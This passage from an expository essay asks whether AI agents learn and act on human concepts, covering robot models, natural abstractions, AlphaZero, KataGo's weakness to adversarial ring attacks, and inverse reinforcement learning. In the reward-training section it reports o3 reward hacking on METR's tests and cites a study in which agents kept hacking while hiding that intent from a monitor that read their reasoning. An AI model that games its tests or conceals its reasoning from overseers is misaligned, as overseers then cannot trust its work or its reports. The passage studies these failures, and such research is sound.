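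*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how one model's information about an object affected its arm. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another one, the model's attention followed the requested object to its new place, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction could influence the arm by two routes, one through the parts of the network that process the image and one directly. Blocking the route through the image reduced the number of times the arm reached the moved object from 29 in 200 trials to none. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model therefore used the image to guide the arm, but a learned link between the instruction and the old location usually had a stronger effect.

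When the object was in its usual place, the model reached it in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the effect of the image and suppressed the direct effect of the instruction, which raised task success with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining.

This robot had information about where the object was and acted partly on it, but a habit influenced it more. It would be misleading to say that it knew the location and decided to go elsewhere, because nothing suggests that it had a rival aim, as a coding agent seeking a high score might. Correcting such a robot in words may not help. According to *RoboThink* (2026), telling a robot "the milk, not the butter" after it has started is often not enough, because it can follow the new instruction only from positions familiar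 from training.

### How reward training could separate words from actions

A language model learns what cheating is mostly from text, and developers also train it to give good answers to questions about how to behave. When they later train it on programming tasks, the reward may depend only on whether the tests pass. Suppose the model exploits the tests with probability $h$ and otherwise writes an honest solution. If an exploit passes with probability $q$ and an honest solution with probability $p$, the expected reward is

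$$J = hq + (1-h)p.$$

Let $h = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where training adjusts $z$ to increase the reward. The push towards exploiting the tests is then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = h(1-h)(q-p).$$

This formula doesn't include what the model would say about the exploit. Training favours the exploit whenever it passes more often than honest work. With invented figures of 0.95 for $q$ and 0.6 for $p$, the push towards the exploit is 0.0035 when the model exploits the tests 1 per cent of the time, and 25 times as strong when it does so half the time. A model that never tries an exploit gets no push. If separate training keeps rewarding the right answers to questions about cheating, the model can learn both to give those answers and to cheat.

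METR offers a similar explanation for o3. The model earned no reward during METR's tests, so it had presumably learned during training to exploit scoring. METR thinks its tests are probably more like the tasks where developers train models to score highly than the conversations where they train them to do what users ask. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the problem comes from optimising imperfect measures with capable models rather than from particular training choices. This is plausible, but Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that some training choices help.

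A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, summarised by Vaid, gives the most direct evidence that reward can weaken the link between what agents write and what they do. A second model could detect reward hacking by reading a coding agent's written reasoning. When the researchers made that model's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong training pressure kept hacking but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. Vaid also cites research in which reward hacking learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

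Nobody has published a comparison of o3's answers and actions on the same questions and tasks before and after reward training, which would settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for robots. They studied three robot models built from the same vision-language model, whose attention followed a named object when someone moved it. After robot training, only one of the three still did this reliably. These robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so reward training isn't the only kind that can weaken the link between a word and what an agent does.

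Reward could still make agents worse at acting on the concepts they can explain. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a model that scores robots' attempts at a task for use as rewards. Robometer gave very low scores when the instruction was about something unrelated, such as picking up a cup. But when the instruction was changed to name a different drawer, its scores went up for robots that had opened the original drawer. Training on such scores would do little to teach a robot which drawer people mean.

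## Do more capable agents arrive at human concepts by themselves?

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting how the rest of the gearbox will move can ignore nearly all of them and track only the angle through which the gear has turned. An AI system that had to predict gearboxes would probably find this angle useful too. If most human concepts are like this, agents will pick them up as they get better at predicting the world and acting in it, and much of the gap between their concepts and ours will close without anyone working on it.

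### Natural abstractions

The gear example comes from *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), which makes three claims. The first is that, in most physical systems, the information about a part that matters far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the part. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. The third is that many different kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

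If $X$ is every detail of the gear, $Y$ is some distant part of the machine and $f(X)$ is the gear's angle, the idea in symbols is that

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

Someone who already knows the angle learns nothing more about $Y$ from the atoms.

Wentworth gives a physical reason to expect such summaries. When balls bounce around in a closed box, even the slightest uncertainty about where they started grows with every collision, until nobody can say where any particular ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box stay the same, so any kind of mind would have only these left to predict with. People use essentially the same quantities to describe a gas.

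Gases and gears suit the hypothesis because physicists and engineers chose their concepts to make predictions. *Complaint* and *jeong* are much less obviously summaries of this kind. Wentworth treats the hypothesis as something to test, for example by training agents in simulated worlds whose best summaries are known and checking whether the agents learn those summaries. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) later wrote out proofs of several of the theoretical results behind the hypothesis, but criticised the project's progress, methods and relevance to making AI safe.

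### Networks that agree about neighbours

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reasoning is that pictures, text and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality, so systems that get better at modelling any of them should move towards the same representation of it.

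One way to measure the agreement is to compare neighbours. Researchers take $n$ photographs with captions, give the photographs to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and find the $k$ closest neighbours of each item in each system. If $V_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of photograph $i$, and $L_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of its caption, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_k(i) \cap L_k(i)|}{k}.$$

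If three of a beach photograph's ten nearest neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, the photograph scores 0.3. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ photographs, two unrelated systems would average $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,001 photographs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the reported convergence between networks comes from the way network size affects the measurements. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of items give even unrelated networks a score above zero, and this score rises with the number of units in the networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

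To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards overall agreement largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

The correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself make the trend disappear, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also point out that the hypothesis is much stronger than its main evidence supports, since sharing neighbours is a far weaker condition than sharing a representation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between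 the measures is harder to interpret because they differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they use neighbours or the whole arrangement.

Two networks could agree perfectly about which things are neighbours and still have different concepts. For example, both could order the same pears from hard to soft, while one counts the softer half as ripe and the other only the softest quarter. The networks may also resemble one another because of their shared human sources, since most of them learned from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write.

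### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its world, whatever its design or training.

The theorem is about worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, such as "fetch the key, then open the chest", and some goals offer a choice between two such sequences. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every probability, with an error of at most

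$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. As a simplified example, suppose a robot will press a worn switch 100 times. It must first commit to one of two outcomes, that the switch will work at most 60 times or that it will work more than 60 times. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. An observer can find out how reliable the switch is by repeating the question with other numbers and noting where the robot's choice changes. The robot couldn't keep choosing well unless its policy already contained that information.

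If the switch works 70 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 0.7 for goals of 10,001 steps. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues show that agents whose goals concern only the next state are an exception, because they can act perfectly without such a model.

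In an experiment, they trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem is a strong result about prediction, but it has limits that matter for the household robot. An agent with even a small failure rate can be badly wrong about rare events. For example, a robot could do well on nearly every errand with a poor idea of how often a dropped tin lands on the eggs. The theorem also doesn't cover worlds the agent sees only in part, such as a kitchen with closed cupboards, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

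### One world, different categories

The theorem also takes a list of states as given and recovers the probabilities of moving between them. It doesn't show how the agent groups those states into concepts.

Suppose a robot has learned exactly how hard a knock each object in the kitchen can take. On an invented scale, an egg survives a knock of 1, a wine glass 2, a teacup 4, a jam jar 15 and a saucepan 500. The robot can't work out from these numbers alone where *fragile* begins. In the cupboard, the family counts the egg, wine glass and teacup as fragile, but in the van they include the jam jar too, because of the knocks they expect and the trouble a breakage would cause them. A robot with padded hands could draw the line elsewhere, or not draw one at all, and still predict breakages just as well.

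A reader's comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones. Wentworth's examples show that short summaries of the world can be very useful. But agents would be sure to share our concepts only if there were a single natural way to summarise each thing, and the commenter takes the existence of rival scientific schools as a sign that there isn't. A more everyday example is the tomato, which is a fruit to botanists but a vegetable in tax law.

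The commenter is still optimistic, because an agent that learns enough useful summaries may well learn the ones people use. People would then have the easier job of finding the right summary inside the agent. This hope is weaker than Wentworth's and seems more likely to come true, but someone would still have to make the agent act on that summary.

### Human chess concepts without human games

Board games are a better test than pictures and captions, because a program can become extremely good at them without learning from people. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests moves, and a search then explores the positions that could follow. If human chess concepts turn up in this network, it can't have copied them from human players.

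McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose rules for judging positions were written by people, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as pins, forks and the arrangement of pawns. For each concept, they trained separate probes on every layer of the network and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, usually on 100,000 positions from human games, and tested them on new positions. They also trained probes on the bare board and on random numbers, to check that the probes' successes came from what the network had computed.

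Probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. From the tenth of its 20 layers onwards, a probe could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Other probes could tell whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, or whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Probes could first detect most of these concepts during the same early period of training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results.

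At first, AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning mostly followed the number and value of the pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became good predictors of its estimates only later.

The probes did less well with some concepts, particularly those involving pawns. McGrath and colleagues think this may be partly due to the method, because their probes could use only a small part of the network's activity, which makes it hard to detect anything spread over many squares. They also warn that a successful probe may have found something that only correlates with the human concept.

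The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score can ignore this capture because its search will play out the exchange before relying on the score. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. The two programs evaluate positions somewhat differently because they are built differently.

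AlphaZero provides the best evidence for convergence because it never saw a human game, but the conditions were unusually favourable. It shares a board, rules and the aim of winning with human players, and no strong player can ignore the safety of the king, whereas people and household robots have much less in common.

### Ideas that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

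They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that its search had considered and rejected. They assumed that AlphaZero chose its line because of some concept, which would appear as a direction $v$ in the network's activity. Let $z_t^+$ be the activity at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activity at the same step of a rejected one. They looked for the simplest direction that was always stronger in the chosen line:

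$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t.$$

For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the directions found in this way were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped it find the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

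Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Together, they got 13 of 52 puzzles right before seeing the analysis and 24 of 52 after.

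In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the sensible one. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. Several moves later, this allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on this concept and two of four in the last set.

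Another concept involved prioritizing space on the board over winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which steer them away from some good moves. AlphaZero learned no such rules. Space, king safety and active pieces are familiar to every chess player, so the unfamiliar part was mostly how AlphaZero combined and ranked them.

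The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. The grandmasters' comments are further evidence that they learned something, since they could often explain the point of a move they had missed. But the study provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues kept the concepts that were easiest to teach to another network, then gave them to people who had studied chess all their lives. Concepts further from what people already know might need much more explanation than a few examples.

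### The rings that Go programs misjudge

In chess, a very capable program had most of the human concepts that researchers looked for, as well as some others. But in the board game Go, programs that play far better than any person lacked something that amateurs grasp easily.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, so players must keep judging which groups are safe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the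 game, and often detected the danger to the ring only one move before losing it.

The attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and he even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones.

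In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it found a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games against the retrained program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that remedy on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. The table shows how often an attacker trained against each program beat it.

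| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any remedy | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practised with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practised with more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The remedies made the programs harder to beat. After the arms race, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had practised against, and one new attacker that beat it 81 per cent of the time at 512 positions per move won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, which differed from the old ones in size, position or the shape of the stones inside. People find all these rings about equally easy to deal with, but the programs had to learn almost every variation separately.

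KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges a group's safety by a local method that breaks down for large groups. The vision transformer also failed, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side is ever penalised for misjudging a ring. The CoinRun agent's training likewise never penalised its shortcut.

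Tseng and colleagues say that the programs fail to represent ring-shaped groups. However, Wang and colleagues compared a network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a group formed a ring in only one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few places at layer 26, so the network does respond to something about the ring. It may represent part of the concept but use it incorrectly. Nobody has yet shown which changes to that activity would correct its play.

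The latest of these tests used a network from May 2024, so they don't establish whether today's Go programs still have the weakness. People may have blind spots too, and nobody has searched as hard for positions that fool them, but this doesn't support the claim that more capable agents arrive at human concepts by themselves. Whether a ring of stones is about to be captured is an objective fact about the board, not a cultural one, and it decides the game, so greater skill should bring this concept if it brings any. Yet KataGo became far better than any human player without it, because its ordinary games almost never required it.

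### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), Kaj Sotala argues that concepts are tools for getting rewards, in a broad sense that includes friendship and status as well as food. On this view, a creature groups situations together when the same kind of action brings rewards in all of them. Sotala gives the example of an agent that learned to play the video game Space Invaders from rewards. Its network represented two screens similarly if their predicted future rewards were similar, even when the screens looked quite different.

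On this view, agents with different rewards will tend to form different concepts of the same world. Before aeroplanes, nobody had to decide whether owning a field meant that others needed permission to fly over it. When aeroplanes arrived, people decided based on what they cared about, including landowners' rights and the convenience of flying. A machine could know all the physics of fields and aeroplanes and still be unable to work out what *ownership* covers, unless it also knew a lot about people.

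Sotala thinks people form some concepts through reward and others out of curiosity or by noticing which things occur together. The latter are the most likely to match Wentworth's summaries. A gardener's concept of *oak* may be one of them, but *weed* isn't, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want there.

Some concepts also depend on how the thinker is built. Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis expect advanced AI systems to share our concept of an electron, to differ more from us in concepts about what one can do with things, and to differ most in concepts that refer to the thinker's own workings, such as *easy to understand*. People call an explanation easy when it takes them little effort, but a machine may have nothing that corresponds to effort, or may find a 400-page proof as easy as a simple sentence. The slightly different notions of a good chess position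 in AlphaZero and Stockfish are a small example of how concepts can vary with the thinker's design.

An AI system that deals with people has to predict them, and it arguably can't do that well without their concepts. It could learn what people find easy to understand without finding anything hard itself, just as an actor can play a murderer convincingly without ever having wanted to kill anyone. Language models probably do something like this already when they rate how much people experience a flower through smell. So a more capable agent may well learn the concept *easy for people to understand* as part of modelling people. Whether it uses the concept when it writes its own explanations depends on whether its goals or training call for it.

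A household robot that can lift 200 kilograms would face this problem with *heavy*. It doesn't need the concept for its own work, because nothing in the house is heavy for it. By watching the family, it could learn which boxes they struggle to lift, and it could correctly say whether a box is heavy if asked. But unless it also applies the family's concept while packing, it will put all the books in one large box that the family can't carry down the stairs.

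## Can a machine learn what people value without sharing their concepts?

By watching the family pack, the household robot could learn what they value as well as which boxes they struggle to lift. If someone carries one small box out to the car and won't let it go in the van, they probably care about what is inside. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent starts with a reward and learns how to act.

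*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces inverse reinforcement learning to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that it might help explain how people and animals learn and could supply the reward a machine needs for its own training. A machine could instead copy what people do, but a reward carries over better to new situations. For example, a machine that infers at home that someone dislikes spinach can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant.

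But people's actions also depend on how they see the situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a more technical forerunner of their 2024 paper. Someone stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes this person knows about the bike lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

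### Inferring a reward and a construal together

In the standard method, the observer sees a path $\zeta$, which is a list of situations $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the person took in each. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible reward $R$:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}.$$

Here $P(R)$ is how plausible the reward was before the observer saw anything, and $P(\zeta)$ scales the results so that they add up to 1. The remaining term is the chance that someone with this reward would take this path:

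$$P(\zeta \mid R) = \prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

$T$ describes how the world works by giving the probability of each next situation after each action. The policy $\pi_{R,T}$ is the best one for someone who wants $R$ in that world, apart from some random error. The standard method therefore assumes that people plan with an accurate and complete picture of the world.

They rarely do. The simplified picture that a person plans with is a construal. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) proposed that people choose a construal by weighing how good a plan it leads to against how much they have to keep in mind. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, describe a driver who wants to overtake a car while another is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. If $C$ is the set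 of objects in the construal, its value is

$$\text{value of } C = V(\pi_C) - |C|,$$

where $V(\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting plan works in the real world and $|C|$ is the number of objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan which takes account of both moving cars is worth 10. Adding the parked car doesn't improve the plan, so the value falls from 8 to 7. Leaving out the car in the passing lane could cause a crash, so the driver should attend to the two moving cars and ignore the parked one.

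Rane and colleagues allow for this by having the observer infer the reward and the construal, written $\tilde T$, at the same time:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde T)\,\prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The sign $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The person now acts on the best plan for the world as they picture it. To find the probability of a reward alone, the observer adds up the probabilities of all combinations that include it.

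### Alice's coffee

In their main example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a bakery that sells her favourite pastry to a fast-food franchise where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in an enclosed courtyard that can only be reached through a building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the franchise.

To see what an observer should conclude, take some invented numbers. Suppose that people who think they can reach both places go to the one they prefer 95 per cent of the time, and that people who think they can't reach the bakery always go to the franchise. The observer starts with even odds on which place Alice prefers.

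The standard method takes for granted that she knows about the way in. The probability that she prefers the bakery is then $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95)$, or 5 per cent. If the observer also gives even odds on whether she knows, there are four equally likely possibilities to begin with:

| Alice prefers | Knows the way in | Chance of going to the franchise | Probability after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 | 2% |
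| Bakery | No | 1 | 33% |
| Franchise | Yes | 0.95 | 32% |
| Franchise | No | 1 | 33% |

The probability that Alice prefers the bakery is now 35 per cent, which is much better than 5 per cent, but the observer would still guess that she prefers the franchise. If Alice doesn't know the way into the bakery, she will go to the franchise whichever she prefers, so one trip can't reveal her preference.

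The observer needs to see Alice choose when she knows she can reach both the bakery and the franchise. Suppose she makes the same trip twice, then goes to a branch of the bakery that opens onto the street, with the franchise next door. The standard method still assigns only a 5 per cent probability to her preferring the bakery, because she went to the franchise twice and the bakery once. The joint method assigns 91 per cent. It also assigns about 95 per cent to her not knowing about the unlocked building, since that explains all three trips without treating any of them as a mistake.

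### How large the error could be

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on what ignoring construals could cost. Let $V_{\text{joint}}$ and $V_{\text{standard}}$ be the total reward, by the person's true standards, that a machine would earn if it acted on the results of each method. Then

$$|V_{\text{joint}} - V_{\text{standard}}| \leq \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|T(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\right|.$$

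Here $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later rewards, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The last factor is the mismatch between the real world and the person's picture of it, taken at the situation and action where they differ most. It ranges from 0 to 2. If a door always opens and someone thinks it opens 90 per cent of the time, their estimates of the chance of getting through and the chance of staying outside are each off by 0.1, so the mismatch is 0.2.

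With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.2, the bound is $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.2 / 0.01 = 18$. The actual loss can't exceed 18 and could be zero. This bound rules out little, because total reward here always lies between −10 and 10, so no mistake could lose more than 20. Alice treats an open way through as a wall, which is a mismatch of 2. That raises the bound to 180, which rules out nothing because it is above the maximum possible loss.

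Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved the bound in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* for an expert whose world differs from the learner's. Alice lives in the same world as her observer and only pictures it differently, so the exact figure may not apply to her. Both papers call the bound tight, but the loss in Viano and colleagues' example is much smaller. In that example, an expert trying to reach a good place slips into a bad one 10 per cent of the time. The learner's world has no such slips, but the learner tries to match how often the expert visited each place, so it deliberately goes to the bad one 10 per cent of the time. With the same discount and mismatch as before, the loss is 1.8.

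### Mazes with hidden shortcuts

Rane and colleagues built three grid mazes to test whether the problem arises in practice. Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had notches, lighter squares that a walker could pass through. Some of the simulated walkers knew about the notches, while others treated every block as solid. Each walker also preferred one of the two goals, so there were four kinds of walker.

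The hard case was the walker who preferred pink but didn't know about notches. This walker could reach the pink goal in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard method identified yellow as the favourite with high confidence, while the joint method correctly identified pink. When the walkers knew about notches, the two methods did about equally well.

The walkers' construals were exactly the two that the joint method considered, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features, and that a short list of construals written in advance would not be enough.

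They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker realised they could go through notches and whether they preferred pink. In the hard case, 70 per cent correctly said the walker preferred pink. In the other three, 98 or 99 per cent got the preference right. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's.

Those correlations cover only four scenarios, and the methods differed mainly in one, so the correlations add little to the result for the hard case. Participants also read in the instructions that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, and that someone who isn't paying attention to notches may think they can't. The study therefore shows that most people can reason about another person's construal when someone has pointed out the possibility, but not how often they would think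 of it themselves.

### Does Alice lack a concept?

Alice knows what an unlocked building is but lacks a fact about this one. The person in the bike lane might lack the concept *bike lane* itself. The formula treats the two cases alike because in both the person plans with a picture that differs from the world. The experiments support the claim that a machine should model how people see their situation, but they are weaker evidence for a claim about concepts in particular.

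In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their susceptibility to temptation. In one of their examples, a walker ends up at a doughnut shop on two outings and a vegetarian café on one. Their model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, because the doughnuts could have tempted the walker on the way there.

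The observer has to represent Alice's picture of the world alongside its own more accurate one, but it doesn't have to share hers. A machine that shared her picture would represent the building as locked, so it couldn't tell her how to get to the bakery.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out how different a machine's concepts could be. They consider people who rate a machine's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. In an experiment from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp and people rated it highly. Lang and Forré treat a rating as a sum over features of the behaviour,

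$$\text{rating} = \sum_i b_i r_i,$$

where $b_i$ is how strongly the person believes feature $i$ is present and $r_i$ is how much they like it. If the machine uses what really happened in place of $b_i$, it learns that people like a hand in front of a ball. If it uses what the rater believed, it learns that they like a grasp.

A purely theoretical result by Lang and Forré suggests that a machine can learn what people value without sharing their concepts, as long as it can reconstruct those concepts from its own. Roughly, they prove that the machine's features can be different from the human ones and more numerous, provided a linear translation turns them into the human ones in a way that fits what people believe about each thing they see. The machine therefore doesn't need to know exactly which features people think in, which nobody has managed to list.

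### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a machine with all our concepts couldn't read our values off our behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $p(R)$. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any planner, one can define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

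$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Someone who wants coffee and plans sensibly behaves exactly like someone who hates coffee and always does the opposite of what would serve them. The same behaviour also fits a person with no preferences who would act the same way whatever they wanted, and a person who wants only to perform each action they perform. Watching for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. Preferring the simplest one doesn't either, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.

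Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation alone. For example, the calculation for Alice assumed that people usually go to the place they like. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but the method needs many like it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a good reason to model construals, but a model that gets the construals slightly wrong runs the same risk.

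### From mazes to traffic

Banerjee and colleagues found a case where the standard method learns a wrong reward that also fails to predict behavior. This matters because a defender of the method might say that a wrong reward does no harm if it predicts what people do. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then gave the method the driver's true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The best fit drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original driver had used about equally. They looked for a scenario that would show this failure, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

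They then tried to infer construals in ten real traffic scenes from recordings published by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention, such as how much they noticed vehicles heading in another direction. Their method reliably recovered each driver's habits from 80 drives, which totaled about 12 minutes.

This is a large step up from coloured mazes, but it covers only half of the problem, because the method was given what the drivers wanted and inferred only what they attended to. The drivers were also simulated, and each attended to a single vehicle throughout. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together, and testing on human drivers, to future work. In a simpler grid world, they also found that a tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect than one to ignore traffic cones. Hitting a parked car carries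 such a large penalty that drivers mostly attended to parked cars whatever their habits, so the habits with the worst consequences may be the hardest to learn from behaviour.

### Do concepts have to come first?

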